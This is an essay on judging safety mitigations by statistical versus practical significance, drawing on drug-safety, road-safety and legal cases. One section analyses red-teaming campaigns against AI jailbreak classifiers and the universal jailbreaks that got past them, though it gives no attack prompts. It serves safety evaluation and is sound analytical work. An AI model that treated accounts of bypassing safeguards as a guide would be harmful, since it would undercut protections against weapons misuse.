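# Deciding whether a safety mitigation is worth deploying: practical and statistical significance when a missed severe failure costs far more than a false alarm

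## The size, certainty and cost of a safety improvement

A safety mitigation is a measure meant to make a harmful failure less likely or less severe. Examples include guard rails on a mountain road, a pharmacist's second check of a prescription, a backup pump in a nuclear plant, and a filter that stops an AI model from giving instructions for a nerve agent. Each has a cost in money, delay or obstructed legitimate activity, so somebody has to decide whether the improvement is worth having. That decision depends on how much the mitigation lowers the risk, how good the evidence for the reduction is, and what the mitigation costs.

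A decision about whether to deploy a mitigation can go wrong in two ways. *Mistaken adoption* means deploying a mitigation that does not repay its cost, and *mistaken rejection* means leaving out one that would have repaid it. The two errors often cost similar sums in ordinary business, but mistaken rejection can be far worse when the mitigation guards against a *severe failure*, a rare event with very large losses. For example, a missing guard rail can lead to the deaths of a busload of people, while an unnecessary one wastes some steel. Because severe failures are rare, there are also few data from which to judge whether the mitigation prevents them. Some people would require the mitigation's proponents to prove a useful effect first, while others would minimise expected loss, limit the largest regret, or let safety outweigh cost. All these approaches use the same few statistical ideas.

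### Effects, chance and importance

The *baseline risk* is the probability of the severe failure in a stated period without the mitigation, and the *effect size* is how much the mitigation changes that risk. If a mitigation lowers a yearly risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, the relative reduction is 50% and the absolute reduction is 1 in 1,000. Lowering the risk from 2 in a million to 1 in a million is also a relative reduction of 50%, but the absolute reduction is a thousand times smaller. Judging whether a mitigation is worth its cost requires the absolute reduction.

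Tests give only an estimate of the effect size, because chance affects any count of failures. Researchers usually deal with chance by calculating a *p-value*. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) define it as the probability that the test statistic (a number measuring how far the data are from what the model predicts) would have been at least as large as it was if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. One of those assumptions is usually the *null hypothesis*, that the mitigation has no effect. A small p-value therefore means that the data would be unusual if the mitigation did nothing. Researchers call a result *statistically significant* when p is at or below a cut-off, usually 0.05, that they are supposed to have fixed in advance.

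People very often read too much into a p-value. The calculation assumes that the mitigation is useless, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the mitigation has a 1% chance of being useless. The p-value also does not measure how much good the mitigation does. That is one of the American Statistical Association's six principles on p-values, which Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) reprinted. Another is that nobody should base a business or policy decision only on whether p passes a threshold.

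A *confidence interval* gives a decision-maker more of the information they need. To build a 95% interval, the analyst tests every possible effect size, not only zero, and keeps those with a p-value above 0.05. These are the effects reasonably compatible with the data. Over a long run of valid uses, 95% of such intervals contain the true effect, but that percentage describes the procedure, not any single interval. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that people make fewer mistakes with estimates and intervals than with significance tests, and are less inclined to declare flatly that an effect exists or does not, though many still overstate how certain the interval is.

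The *power* of a test is the probability that it will give a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. A test with low power will usually miss the effect, so a non-significant result is little evidence that the effect is absent. Greenland and colleagues note that noise in a small study can hide even a large effect, and that a trivial effect can reach significance if the study is large enough.

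An effect has *practical significance* when it is large enough to justify the mitigation's cost. A p-value can't establish this, because its calculation doesn't include the cost. An effect can have either statistical or practical significance without the other. In an invented example where it has both, a highway authority paints reflective lines on several hundred bends, and crashes fall from 400 in one year to 300 in the next. If nothing else changed, chance alone would produce a fall that large about once in 10,000 tries, so the result is statistically significant. It is also practically significant, because the paint costs little compared with the benefit of preventing that many crashes.

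Suppose instead that the authority paints a single junction, where crashes fall from ten to seven. A one-sided test, which counts only results in the favourable direction, gives p of about 0.31, which is far from significant. But preventing three crashes a year for the price of some paint is an excellent bargain if the estimate is even roughly right. If the authority had rebuilt the junction for several million dollars and crashes had fallen from ten to nine, the result would be neither significant nor, on any ordinary valuation, worth the money. The remaining combination is an effect that is significant but not worth having. Clairmont (2025), an evaluator of public programmes, gives the example of a scheme that raises test scores by half a point on a 100-point scale, which would pass any test of significance with enough pupils in the sample.

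The painted junction is the troublesome case for safety. Hauer (1983) argued that knowledge of transport safety accumulates gradually from small, noisy and diverse experiments, and that using significance tests unquestioningly amounts to "a self-inflicted learning disability". If none of the small studies finds a statistically significant effect, and readers conclude each time that the measure does nothing, nobody combines their results.

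### Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers

A recent AI case involves most of these difficulties, and has published figures for both the benefit and the drawbacks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them to withhold information that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets around such training. To catch jailbreaks, the company added *classifiers*, which are additional AI models that read a conversation as it happens and block it when it looks harmful. The drawbacks are that classifiers use computing power and sometimes block a legitimate request, which is called a *wrongful refusal*.

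Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first built a prototype that put robustness ahead of everything else. About 183 active red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which was far too much for it to be worth deploying.

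An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, had much lower costs. The guarded model refused over 95% of attacks that used techniques held out of training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers conclude in the abstract that the system maintains "deployment viability".

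Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says the increase in refusals "was not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000 conversations". The paper's results section makes a weaker claim, calling the increase small and giving confidence intervals. The announcement's claim is less reassuring than it sounds. An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 extra refusals. The published intervals use the ordinary binomial formula, and comparing them treats the refusal rates with and without the classifiers as if they came from separate samples. The description suggests that the same 5,000 conversations went through both versions. If so, 19 extra refusals would be hard to attribute to chance, because the filter can add refusals but hardly remove any.

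The 0.38-point increase in refusals reported in the announcement was not statistically significant, but at a million conversations a day it would mean 3,800 additional refusals daily. These would not be spread evenly across topics. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of users' chemistry conversations beyond those the model itself refused, and that the false-alarm rate reached 26% on a set of very hard chemistry questions.

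A year later, Anthropic's own researchers viewed the same figures less favourably. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write that the overhead and the 0.38% "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system. (They call 0.38% a refusal rate, but the 2025 paper reports it as an increase in the refusal rate.) The rise in refusals was not statistically significant, but it still mattered in practice.

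Cunningham and colleagues then compared four systems. The *last-generation* system uses one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. The *exchange classifier* is a single, larger filter that reads the reply together with the prompt. In the *two-stage cascade*, a small classifier screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a bigger one. The *production-grade* system replaces that small classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity that takes almost no compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide.

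Red-teamers tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a *high-risk vulnerability* whenever one attack succeeded on more than five of the eight. An answer counted as a success if it gave at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The compute figures in the table cover the safeguard alone, with the last-generation system set at 100. The refusal figures are the share of live traffic that each system blocked. The production-grade system ran in a trial alongside the live service, so its figure is the share it would have blocked.

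| System | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Relative compute | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

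The refusal figures include justified refusals, so they overstate the wrongful ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the production-grade system cut refusals by 87%, but that is relative to the 2025 system's rate of 0.38%. The last-generation system here is a later implementation that refused 0.073% of traffic, and relative to that rate the drop is about a third.

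How strong is the evidence that the exchange classifier is safer than the last-generation system? The observed rate is a little under half. Between them the two systems had 15 vulnerabilities in 921,000 queries, and 24.5% of those queries went to the exchange classifier. If the true rates were equal, and if queries were independent trials, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up there, and about 3.7 of them would have done so on average. The chance of seeing two or fewer is

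P(X ≤ 2) = Σ C(15, k) × 0.245^k × 0.755^(15−k), for k = 0, 1, 2,

which comes to about 0.25. That is the one-sided exact p-value. The same calculation for the production-grade system, with 1 vulnerability against 13, gives about 0.15. By the usual convention neither improvement is significant.

The p-value for the two-stage cascade is about 0.11. It is lower than the exchange classifier's because the cascade received more than twice as many queries. The two estimated rates are almost identical, so the lower p-value is not evidence of a larger effect.

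The confidence interval is more informative. For the exchange classifier, the 95% interval on the ratio of its vulnerability rate to the last-generation rate runs from about 0.05 to about 2.1, so the data are compatible with anything from a 95% reduction in vulnerabilities to a doubling. The test also had very little power. Given the 13 vulnerabilities in the last-generation system, only a count of zero would have been significant at the 5% level, and a classifier that truly halved the rate would have achieved that in 226,000 queries only about 12% of the time.

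All of these figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because queries are not independent trials. A red-teamer sends thousands of queries while refining a single idea, and any success depends on the failures before it. One skilled participant can also find several vulnerabilities. The effective number of trials is probably closer to the number of people, or of distinct lines of attack, than to the number of queries, which makes the uncertainty larger. The denominators also depend partly on the systems being tested, because Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused.

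The campaigns differed in other ways too. From the two-stage cascade onwards, the organisers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, paid relatively more for universal attacks, and gave participants sample questions with the marking schemes. Better-informed attackers should make the later systems look worse than they would have under the earlier conditions. But the systems also guarded different models, and a newer model may resist some attacks without help from any classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much for the exchange classifier's result, because the 2025 work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifier. Their argument is reasonable, but testing both classifiers on one model would be stronger evidence. The count for the cascade also leaves out universal jailbreaks that experts outside the bounty programme found with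 substantial effort and automated tools.

The exchange classifier appears to halve the rate of serious vulnerabilities and refuses fewer requests, but it needs 50% more compute than the last-generation safeguard. If that safeguard cost about as much as the 2025 version, roughly 24% of the cost of running the model, the upgrade adds about 12% to the bill. Someone who insists on p below 0.05 will reject it, while someone who thinks a successful weapons-related jailbreak could be catastrophic may decide that a probable halving is worth the money, even on weak evidence. More analysis of the same 15 vulnerabilities won't settle this, because they disagree about whether it is worse to pay for an upgrade that doesn't work or to reject one that does.

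Replacing the last-generation system with the production-grade one is much easier to justify. The new system uses 3.5% of the compute, refuses less, and had about a quarter of the vulnerability rate. A p-value of 0.15 is hardly an objection when the safety gain doesn't have to offset extra compute or refusals. The one serious worry is that the new system might be less safe. The 95% interval extends to a vulnerability rate 1.8 times the old one, so the data don't rule this out, but they suggest the new system is safer.

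### Adding a safeguard and relying on one

In that comparison, the company runs a model either way and is choosing which filter to use. In other cases, the company would not run the model without the safeguard. The greater harm of a severe failure raises the standard of proof in one of these situations and lowers it in the other.

In an invented example that assumes for now that a severe failure has a price, a model without safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $10 billion loss, which is an expected loss of $10 million a year. If the model will run anyway, a safeguard that costs $1 million a year pays for itself once it removes a tenth of the risk. If the failure were ten times as costly, the expected loss would be $100 million a year, and the safeguard would need to remove only a hundredth of the risk. The worse the failure, the smaller the effect that needs credible evidence,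 and the more sense it makes to act on a promising result with p of 0.25.

Now suppose the model brings in $2 million a year and the company will release it only with the safeguard. After paying for the safeguard, the company has $1 million left to set against the remaining risk. If a failure would cost $10 billion, release is worthwhile only if the safeguard removes at least 90% of the risk. If a failure would cost $100 billion, the safeguard must remove at least 99%. In this case, a more costly failure calls for a better safeguard and stronger proof that it works, because the alternative is not to release the model, and any risk the safeguard leaves would not exist without the release.

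In 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model it already offered to the public. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, it may also deploy increasingly capable models as long as safeguards reduce the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic hoped the classifiers would do this for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training build weapons of mass destruction. A company may therefore adopt a safeguard on modest evidence, because adding it can do little harm, and later use it to help justify releasing a more dangerous model.

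A company changing the filter on a model already in service can reasonably act on the count of 1 vulnerability against 13. The comparison with an older filter is little help to a company deciding whether to release a model it would otherwise keep back, because that company needs to know how often a determined attacker, perhaps with more time and better tools than the bounty hunters had, would get through the new filter.

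## The view that a mitigation must first be shown to work

A company that rejects the exchange classifier because p is 0.25 is following the old rule that whoever proposes a measure must show that it works before it is deployed. There are good reasons for the rule, though it can look perverse when the measure guards against a catastrophe.

One argument for this view is that chance makes many useless mitigations appear to work. Suppose engineers propose 100 mitigations, only 10 of which have any effect, and run a one-sided test on each at the 5% level with 80% power. On average, 8 of the 10 effective mitigations pass, but so do 4.5 of the 90 useless ones, so more than a third of those that pass are useless. With 30% power, the share rises to 60%. A company that skipped the tests and deployed everything would adopt all 90 useless mitigations.

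The people who run the tests often want a particular result, too. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a trial of celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, whose authors reported that it caused fewer ulcers over six months than other painkillers. They left out the twelve-month data, which they already had and which showed no advantage.

Some measures that are expected to protect people harm them instead. Doctors had reason to think that pushing blood sugar closer to normal would help patients with type 2 diabetes. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2018), reports in a background document that 257 patients died under this intensive treatment and 203 under standard treatment in a randomised trial called ACCORD. The hazard ratio, which here compares the death rates in the two groups, was 1.22, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 1.46. This result is a good argument against adopting intensive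 treatment on plausibility alone, although the evidence of harm isn't overwhelming.

A mitigation that doesn't work can still do harm. An ineffective second check takes pharmacists away from work that would catch errors, and a filter that stops no attackers can still block chemistry students. People may also take risks because they trust the measure, as when a company releases a dangerous model because it trusts a filter that doesn't work.

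Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson formalized this way of thinking in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). A test can reject a null hypothesis that is true (a type I error) or fail to reject one that is false (a type II error). They proposed capping the long-run rate of type I errors and then choosing the test that minimizes type II errors. When the null hypothesis is that a mitigation does nothing, a type I error leads to adopting a mitigation that doesn't work, and a type II error can lead to rejecting one that does. Researchers now commonly accept a type I error rate of 5% and a type II error rate of 20%. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice of balance between the two errors to a jury's and left it to the investigator, who might set it according to the consequences of each error.

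The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that data support a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. If a nuclear plant without a backup pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing its cooling, it has a 99% chance of getting through ten years safely. Ten safe years with the pump would therefore be almost no evidence that the pump helps.

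### Testing for a useful effect

A mitigation can pass a severe test of whether it has any effect and still do too little to be worth deploying. The psychologist Daniël Lakens therefore urges researchers to specify a *smallest effect size of interest* and design their tests around it. Medical researchers use a similar concept, the *minimum important difference*, which is the smallest change that would matter to a patient. Researchers have to set the minimum before they see the data, because afterwards they can easily choose one that the result already meets.

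In an invented example, a hospital group is considering whether a second pharmacist should check every high-risk prescription. A check costs $4 and a serious dosing error costs $2,000 on average, so checking must prevent at least 2 errors per 1,000 prescriptions to pay for itself. The group makes that its minimum and then runs a randomised trial. It finds 200 errors in 20,000 unchecked prescriptions and 140 in 20,000 checked ones. The check therefore appears to prevent 3 errors per 1,000. The standard error, which measures how much chance would move that estimate from trial to trial, is

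√(0.010 × 0.990 / 20,000 + 0.007 × 0.993 / 20,000) = 0.00092,

or 0.92 per 1,000. The 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 4.8. All of it lies above zero, but the useful minimum of 2 falls inside it.

A *minimum-effect test* works like the ordinary test against zero but sets the null hypothesis at the minimum, so a significant result means that the check prevents more than 2 errors per 1,000. In both tests, the analyst subtracts the null value from the estimate of 3 and divides by 0.92. The higher this number, the lower the p-value.

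An *equivalence test* is used to support the claim that an effect is too small to matter. Its usual form is two one-sided tests, or TOST. The analyst sets a bound on each side of zero, here 2 errors prevented and 2 errors added per 1,000. The first test's hypothesis is that the check prevents 2 or more, and the second's is that it adds 2 or more. The analyst may call the effect negligible only if both hypotheses are rejected, so the larger p-value determines the result. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds.

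A *non-inferiority test* has a bound only on the harmful side. This bound, the *non-inferiority margin*, is the largest loss the decision-maker will tolerate. The test suits cases where the new option has another advantage, such as a lower price, and only needs to be not much worse than the old one. Suppose the hospital group sets the margin at 1 extra error per 1,000.

| Test | Hypothesis under attack | One-sided p | Conclusion |
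|---|---|---|---|
| Against zero | The check prevents no errors | 0.0005 | It prevents some |
| Minimum effect | It prevents 2 per 1,000 or fewer | 0.14 | The trial has not shown that it repays its cost |
| Equivalence | It prevents or adds 2 per 1,000 or more | 0.86 | The trial has not shown that the effect is negligible |
| Non-inferiority | It adds 1 per 1,000 or more | Below 0.0001 | It is not materially worse than no check |

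These verdicts are consistent. The check prevents some errors, but the trial was too small to show whether it prevents enough. Mayo's method gives a graded answer. The claim that the check prevents more than 2 errors per 1,000 passes with a severity of 0.86, because a check that prevented exactly 2 per 1,000 would have produced a weaker result 86% of the time.

Someone who insists on proof would leave the check out for now and collect more data, which could take a long time. If the true effect is 3 per 1,000, a trial needs about 144,000 prescriptions in each group to have a 90% chance of showing that the effect exceeds 2 per 1,000. Showing that it exceeds zero takes only 16,000 in each group.

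The decision also depends on how much an error costs. At $4,000 per error, the minimum falls to 1 per 1,000, the p-value against it drops to 0.015, and the same trial justifies the check. This view therefore does take the stakes into account. But the proponent still has to demonstrate the effect from counted failures, and severe failures seldom happen often enough for that.

### The diabetes-drug margins

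A regulator can also reverse the burden of proof by requiring data that reject the hypothesis of harm. The FDA did this with diabetes drugs. Before 2008, manufacturers had to show that their drugs lowered blood sugar, and the trials provided little information about cardiovascular risk. FDA reviewers counted 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events in the programmes for saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin, respectively. Even if 40 events were split evenly between two equal groups, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio would reach almost 1.9, so the trials could not have ruled out an 80% increase in heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

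Meanwhile there were worrying results from other treatments. An analysis that pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, suggested that it raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. A majority of the FDA's advisers, meeting in July 2008, thought it reasonable to require an upper bound somewhere from 1.2 to 1.4. The guidance that followed in December, which the FDA reprints in the 2018 document, used two bounds:

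- Before approval, the upper end of the 95% interval on the cardiovascular risk ratio had to be below 1.8.
- If it lay between 1.3 and 1.8 and the drug's benefits otherwise supported approval, the manufacturer would generally have to run a further trial after launch, to bring it below 1.3.
- If it was already below 1.3, a further trial would generally be unnecessary.

Under an ordinary test of harm, a small, uninformative trial helps the manufacturer, because it will probably find no significant harm. Under these rules, such a trial keeps the drug off the market. The looser first bound lets patients have a promising drug sooner, while its risks are still somewhat uncertain.

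The difference between the bounds is large in practice. With two equal groups, the number of events needed for a 90% chance of excluding a ratio M, if the drug is in truth harmless, is about

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln M)².

For M = 1.8 that is 122 events, and for M = 1.3 it is 611. The organisers of SUSTAIN-6, a pre-approval trial of semaglutide in 3,297 patients, planned to collect at least 122 events.

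A drug can meet the margin even when the data show that it is harmful. An interval from 1.25 to just under 1.8 satisfies the first bound but rules out the drug being harmless. In its guidance, the FDA warned that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound below 1.8. The interval for Anthropic's production-grade classifier reached about 1.8 times the old vulnerability rate. By the 2008 standard, the classifier would have been a borderline case for provisional approval, and its developers would have had to run a much larger trial.

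By 2018 eight drugs had completed trials under the guidance. None showed an increase in the main cardiovascular events, and some reduced them. The FDA announced in the Federal Register (2020) that it was withdrawing the guidance in light of these results. The replacement, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), sets minimum exposure to the drug instead of a risk bound for every drug: 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials, at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years, with minimum numbers of older patients and of people with heart or kidney disease. The FDA can still demand evidence that rules out a given degree of risk if it has a specific concern. It still listed the replacement as a draft in May 2026.

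The new minimum is a weaker test of heart safety. If 1 patient in 100 has an event each year, 4,000 patient-years on the drug and as many in a comparison group produce about 80 events. Even if those events were split equally between the groups, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their event rates would reach 1.55. The FDA could reasonably accept this weaker test after eight reassuring trials, but it could not have known how those trials would turn out before they were run.

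### Uplift studies for AI models

The proposal in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) would apply the reversed burden of proof to AI models. An *uplift study* measures how much a model adds to what people can do with ordinary tools such as web search. Developers can use one to decide whether a model needs safeguards against weapons-related misuse. The paper recommends comparing people alone, the model alone, and people using the model. Its main measure is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. Because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, the studies would use safer proxy tasks. Researchers would first have to show that results on these proxies predict performance on similar tasks.

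They argue that missing a dangerous uplift is worse than raising a false alarm, and that statistical practice should reflect this. Researchers should choose the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, for instance a ratio of 5, and recruit enough people to have 95% power to detect it at the 5% significance level. If a study finds no significant uplift, researchers should run an equivalence test before claiming safety. They should also register their plans in advance, through a secure channel if the details are sensitive.

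Raising power from the customary 80% to 95% is practical when the task is not too hard. If 5% of unaided people succeed and 25% of those with the model do, the number of people needed per group rises from 47 to about 77. With success rates of 1% and 5%, 95% power takes about 470 per group. At a 5% significance level, 95% power makes the rates of missed effects and false alarms equal, which removes the usual bias against detecting danger. However, if a missed severe failure is far worse than a false alarm, it seems the test should be biased towards detecting danger.

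The proposal does lean towards caution in its treatment of multiple tests. A researcher who runs ten independent tests on a harmless model, each at the 5% level, has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. If the ten tests are one-sided and each began with 95% power, the correction raises the chance that a given test misses a real effect from 5% to 24%. Vaccaro and colleagues want lenient corrections, and ask researchers to also report uncorrected p-values, effect sizes and intervals.

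The choice of margin is the weakest part of the proposal. If researchers set the equivalence bound at a ratio of 5, a model that quadruples the success rate can count as safe. A ratio also doesn't distinguish a rise from 1 in a million to 4 in a million from a rise from 10% to 40%. When unaided people never succeed, the ratio is infinite, which counts as a warning under the proposal. A developer worried about misuse doesn't need to rule out that the model makes people *less* capable of harm, so the upper half of the equivalence test, in effect a non-inferiority test, would be enough.

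### Reading "not significant" as "safe"

Demanding proof is risky because people apply the demand to harms as well as benefits, and then treat an unproven harm as absent. In trials of muraglitazar, another diabetes drug, 13 of 2,374 patients on the drug developed heart failure, against 1 of 1,351 in the comparison groups. The relative risk was 7.43, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 56.8 and a p-value of 0.053. Because the p-value was just above the usual 0.05 threshold, a report could accurately but misleadingly say there was "no significant increase in heart failure", even though the observed risk was about seven times as high.

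The best-known case is rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. Regulators approved it in 1999. According to a defence of Merck published with *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, the application for approval included about 60 randomised trials in roughly 10,000 patients, which gave "no evidence of statistically significant thrombotic cardiovascular events" (heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by blood clots).

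That is much weaker reassurance than it seems. Suppose half the patients took rofecoxib and each trial lasted three months on average. If the drug was harmless, the trials would have produced about 20 events at the rate later seen in patients on placebo, 0.78 per 100 patient-years. An even split between the two groups would have given a 95% interval for the risk ratio that reached 2.4. On those assumptions, the trials could not have excluded a doubling of the risk, and they would have failed to meet the FDA's later upper bound of 1.8.

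Two larger trials found about a doubling of risk. VIGOR compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* gives the relative risk of cardiovascular events as 2.37, with an interval from 1.39 to 4.06 and a p-value of 0.0016. APPROVe compared the drug with placebo in 2,586 patients. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 thrombotic events on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The relative risk was 1.92 and the p-value 0.008. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than four years after the FDA received the VIGOR results.

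VIGOR's result was statistically significant, so a lack of significance can't explain the delay. Heart attack rates were 0.5% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts that people at first attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. To account for the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, and nobody had shown that it had such an effect. A consistent demand for proof would have applied to this explanation too.

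Even a steady risk takes time to reach statistical significance, because events have to accumulate. In APPROVe, the difference between the groups became significant only after 18 months, and some people misread this as evidence that the risk began then. *Tips from Other Journals* summarises a pooled analysis of rofecoxib trials that disputed the 18-month claim. The analysis counted 52 heart attacks on the drug and 12 in control groups, and found that the length of the trial made no significant difference to the risk. It also found no significant protective effect of naproxen, but that does not show that naproxen has no such effect.

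Estimates of the harm from rofecoxib vary. *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* (Mayor, 2005) reports an estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States, based on a study of patients in a Californian health plan. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* suggests a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide, which it gets by multiplying 80 million users by the APPROVe trial's excess of 16 per 1,000. That figure is probably too high, since many users must have taken the drug for far less time than the trial's patients.

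The US Supreme Court considered a related mistake in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy whose nasal form contained zinc. The company had received reports of users losing their sense of smell and had not told investors. When shareholders sued for fraud, Matrixx argued that the reports did not matter to investors unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case, but an appeals court reinstated it, and the Supreme Court sided with the shareholders, 9–0.

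The Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011) quotes the central passage of the opinion. Adverse reports alone are not enough to require disclosure, because their existence doesn't show that the drug caused the events reported. Something more is needed, which need not be statistical significance and can come from "the source, content, and context of the reports". The Court gave weight to a Matrixx press release. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* explains that the release implied studies had cleared Zicam, when the company had done none.

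The ruling is narrower than critics of significance testing sometimes suggest. The justices were deciding whether a fraud suit could proceed, and what a reasonable investor would want to know. Tortini's *De-Zincing the Matrixx* (2011), a lawyer's commentary, stresses that proof of causation was not at issue. An investor can sensibly want to hear of a danger to the company's main product long before anyone has proved it. The decision supports setting different standards of evidence for different actions, but it doesn't support adopting a mitigation on the basis of anecdotes.

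### Whether the fault lies in the method

The American Statistical Association tried to stop such misreadings with a statement in 2016. The statement warns against deciding by a threshold and against confusing significance with importance. It also says that a large p-value is not in itself evidence for the null hypothesis, since many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better. Researchers are required to disclose how many analyses they ran and how they chose which to report, a requirement that the choice of the six-month celecoxib results would violate. The statement does not call for an end to significance tests, but it lists methods that could supplement or replace p-values, including confidence intervals, Bayesian methods and decision theory.

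Defenders of significance testing agree with most of this but reply that it describes bad practice. Mayo argued this in her comment on the statement, *Don't Throw Out the Error Control Baby With the Bad Statistics Bathwater*, and Lakens made the same case in *The Practical Alternative to the p Value Is the Correctly Used p Value* (2021). By Mayo's reasoning, the rofecoxib application was no evidence of safety if the trials had little chance of revealing a doubled risk. By Lakens's, anyone who wanted to claim safety should have set an upper bound on the risk and tried to rule out anything larger. The FDA's 2008 guidance applied this approach to another class of drugs.

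This reply succeeds as a defence of the mathematics, but it is less convincing as a defence of requiring significance in practice. Even trained researchers often misread p-values, and Hauer complained that road engineers dismissed useful measures one small study at a time. An equivalence test prevents that error only if somebody insists on running it, and a product's maker has little reason to volunteer for a test that a small trial will fail.

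Even when used correctly, statistical tests leave cases like the pharmacist's check undecided, so the hospital group needs a default in the meantime. For the diabetes drugs, the default was to keep an unproven product off the market, which protected patients from a possible harm. Requiring the same proof for a mitigation leaves patients exposed to a possible harm. On the trial's best estimate, the group saves $4,000 in pharmacists' time and loses $6,000 through errors for every 1,000 prescriptions that go unchecked while it waits.

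## The view that expected loss should decide

The hospital group should start the second check of prescriptions now, according to the reasoning of the health economist Karl Claxton. The *expected net benefit* of a mitigation is the probability-weighted loss it avoids minus its cost. For the second check, this is $2,000 per 1,000 prescriptions. Leaving the check out has an expected net benefit of zero, so on this view the check is the better choice regardless of the trial's p-value of 0.14.

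Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not it differs significantly from the others. The service has to do something for the next patient, and carrying on as before is one of the options. If it keeps an old treatment only because the advantage of a better-looking one isn't significant, it loses health or money on average and gets nothing in return. Claxton treats whether to pay for more research as a separate decision, and uncertainty still matters there. The hospital group can adopt the check and keep studying it, although if it checks every prescription, it will have no unchecked ones for comparison.

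This argument has had some practical influence. *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, a University of York case study for the UK's assessment of university research, describes work that began with the 1999 paper. It cites funding from NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to offer, as evidence of the work's importance.

The underlying theory is older than health economics. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Abraham Wald treated a statistical test as a choice between actions, each with a loss that depends on the truth, and judged a procedure by its average loss. Neyman and Pearson had already written about accepting and rejecting hypotheses, but *The analogy between decision and inference* points out that those words leave out the profits and costs of any real decision.

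Wald's average loss still depends on the true state of the world, which nobody knows. Leonard Savage addressed this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by showing that anyone whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency acts as if they assigned a probability to each possible state and a utility to each outcome, and then maximised expected utility. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer turned this into a practical method for business in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which includes a way to calculate the value of further information before collecting it.

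Not every statistician accepted this view. The philosopher Henry Kyburg, in *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities*, calls Ronald Fisher, who popularised significance tests, the great exception among the modern giants of the field. Fisher thought subjective beliefs were irrelevant to science and scorned statistical decision theory. His complaint has some force for a scientist who is deciding what to believe and can always suspend judgement, but a pharmacist with a prescription has to either check it or leave it unchecked.

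### The break-even effect

Suppose a severe failure has a baseline risk p, the mitigation removes a fraction r of that risk, and the failure would cost L. The mitigation then avoids an expected loss of p × r × L, and it is worth deploying when

p × r × L > C,

where C is its cost over the same period. Dividing both sides by p × L gives the *break-even effect*, the smallest risk reduction that repays the cost:

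break-even r = C / (p × L).

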